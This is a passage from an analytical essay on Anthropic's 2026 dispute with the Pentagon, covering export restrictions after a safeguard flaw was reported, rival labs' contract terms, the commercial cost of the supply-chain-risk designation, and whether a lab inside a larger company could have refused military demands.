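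The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as an export. Anthropic interpreted the order as an effective ban and disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. No US administration had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model before.

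Amazon could set this off without using its shares, data centres or sales network because its researchers could test the model and the White House took its chief executive's calls. There is no evidence that Jassy wanted the models withdrawn, and Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. It also seems reasonable to tell a government about a flaw that could help attackers. But Amazon sells competing models, and an independent lab can't stop such a partner from discussing the lab's weaknesses with officials.

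If Amazon had owned Anthropic, Jassy would have had less reason to mention the flaw, because the model would have been his own company's product. Anthropic might have avoided the restrictions, but the government might not have learned of a serious failure in Anthropic's safeguards.

In this episode, unlike in the Pentagon dispute, the government objected that safeguards were too weak. But Nolan reports that the fight over military use had made Trump's technology officials more hostile to Anthropic, which may help explain why the company got only 90 minutes' notice.

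### Whether rivals adopted the two limits

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Altman announced that the agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy". An OpenAI official said the company's red lines were the same as Anthropic's.

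If OpenAI's limits only repeat current law, a change in the law could remove them. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms within a day of Anthropic's refusal, so those terms presumably lacked whatever the Pentagon had objected to in Anthropic's. Altman later told employees that the Pentagon had made clear OpenAI would not get to make operational decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft sides with AI startup Anthropic in legal fight with Pentagon*. He also admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was amending some of the wording.

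Bad relations are another possible explanation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Officials who felt that way might have refused Anthropic a clause they would accept from another company. Without the full contracts, it's hard to tell how much of the difference was in the wording.

Google and xAI did less to associate themselves with Anthropic's position. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic's rivals signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have accepted the two limits in a form that binds the military.

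Many employees at other AI labs sympathised with Anthropic. Thirty-seven people from OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported its request to suspend the designation. They told the court that today's models produce false information, that even developers can't fully explain the models' decisions, and that nobody can undo a lethal mistake. They also argued that people behave differently if they know AI could be watching them. For example, a journalist might hesitate to call a military source even if nobody is investigating either of them.

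On the four tests of influence, Anthropic's limits do reasonably well on timing, since they were in place before the Pentagon made its demand. OpenAI copied the language, at least in public, and explicitly compared its position with Anthropic's. But OpenAI also said that law and policy already contained the principles, which, if true, would be a common cause of both companies' positions. OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff and from the users who were downloading Claude that weekend. Anthropic probably made it embarrassing for OpenAI to sign without mentioning surveillance and weapons, but there is no sign that it persuaded a competitor to turn down a contract.

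The government's response may even discourage rivals from setting their own limits. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. A rival now has to weigh praise for copying Anthropic against the risk of losing military customers, and the September ruling made that risk much clearer.

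### What the refusal cost

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so it could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Losing business customers was the greater worry, because they accounted for about 80% of its revenue, which was running at roughly $19 billion a year in early March (The News International's *AI rivalry*). If Hegseth's first description of the ban had been right, every business with a government contract would have had to choose between that contract and Claude.

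The formal designation was much narrower, but its limits are still unclear. A contractor may not know whether the ban covers an accounting program that runs on Claude, or software that its military and civilian staff share. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to avoid the question. Lockheed Martin, one of the largest contractors, said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single AI supplier, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That was probably bad news for Anthropic, since a customer that can easily switch suppliers has little reason to defend it.

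Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The company has a reason to claim a high figure while the case continues, and no court has confirmed one. The appeals court was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation because investors' valuation of the company had reportedly risen from about $380 billion in February to more than $900 billion after the exclusion. But a company can grow quickly and still miss out on customers it would otherwise have won.

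The dispute continued after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which sounds much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. The shares had closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at around $88 before the market opened on the 20th. New shares often swing in their first days, so it's hard to say how much of the fall his comments caused.

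### Whether a division of a larger company could have refused

In an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson finds it hard to imagine Microsoft, Google or OpenAI refusing the Pentagon as Anthropic did. She thinks Anthropic's commercial success gave its refusal weight, since a struggling start-up would have attracted much less attention. If she is right, the refusal needed both independence and a strong market position.

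A lab owned by a larger company would have had to persuade its parent to risk far more than Anthropic did. The Pentagon could have threatened the parent's cloud contracts, office software and other government business over one lab's terms of use. Amazon wouldn't defend Anthropic to Hegseth even when it was only an investor. A year before the dispute began, Google had withdrawn its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A lab's leaders could have resigned in protest, but they couldn't have made the parent refuse the Pentagon's demands.

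A serious argument against independence is that a rich parent company could easily absorb the loss of a $200 million contract, pay for years of litigation, and reassure commercial customers who feared that their supplier might fail. It would also be harder to punish. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off one company's models, and replacing Microsoft's software or Amazon's cloud would be a far bigger job. Officials might therefore have settled with a large contractor on terms they wouldn't give Anthropic. Microsoft's brief shows that large contractors are sometimes willing to oppose the Pentagon in public.

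But Microsoft was asking to keep selling to the military, not refusing to, and a parent company's bargaining power helps a lab only if the parent wants to use it. A large parent could also avoid a dispute more easily, by quietly keeping the lab's model out of the contested work and offering the Pentagon a different one. The lab would keep its limits, but its competitors might never hear that it had refused anything.
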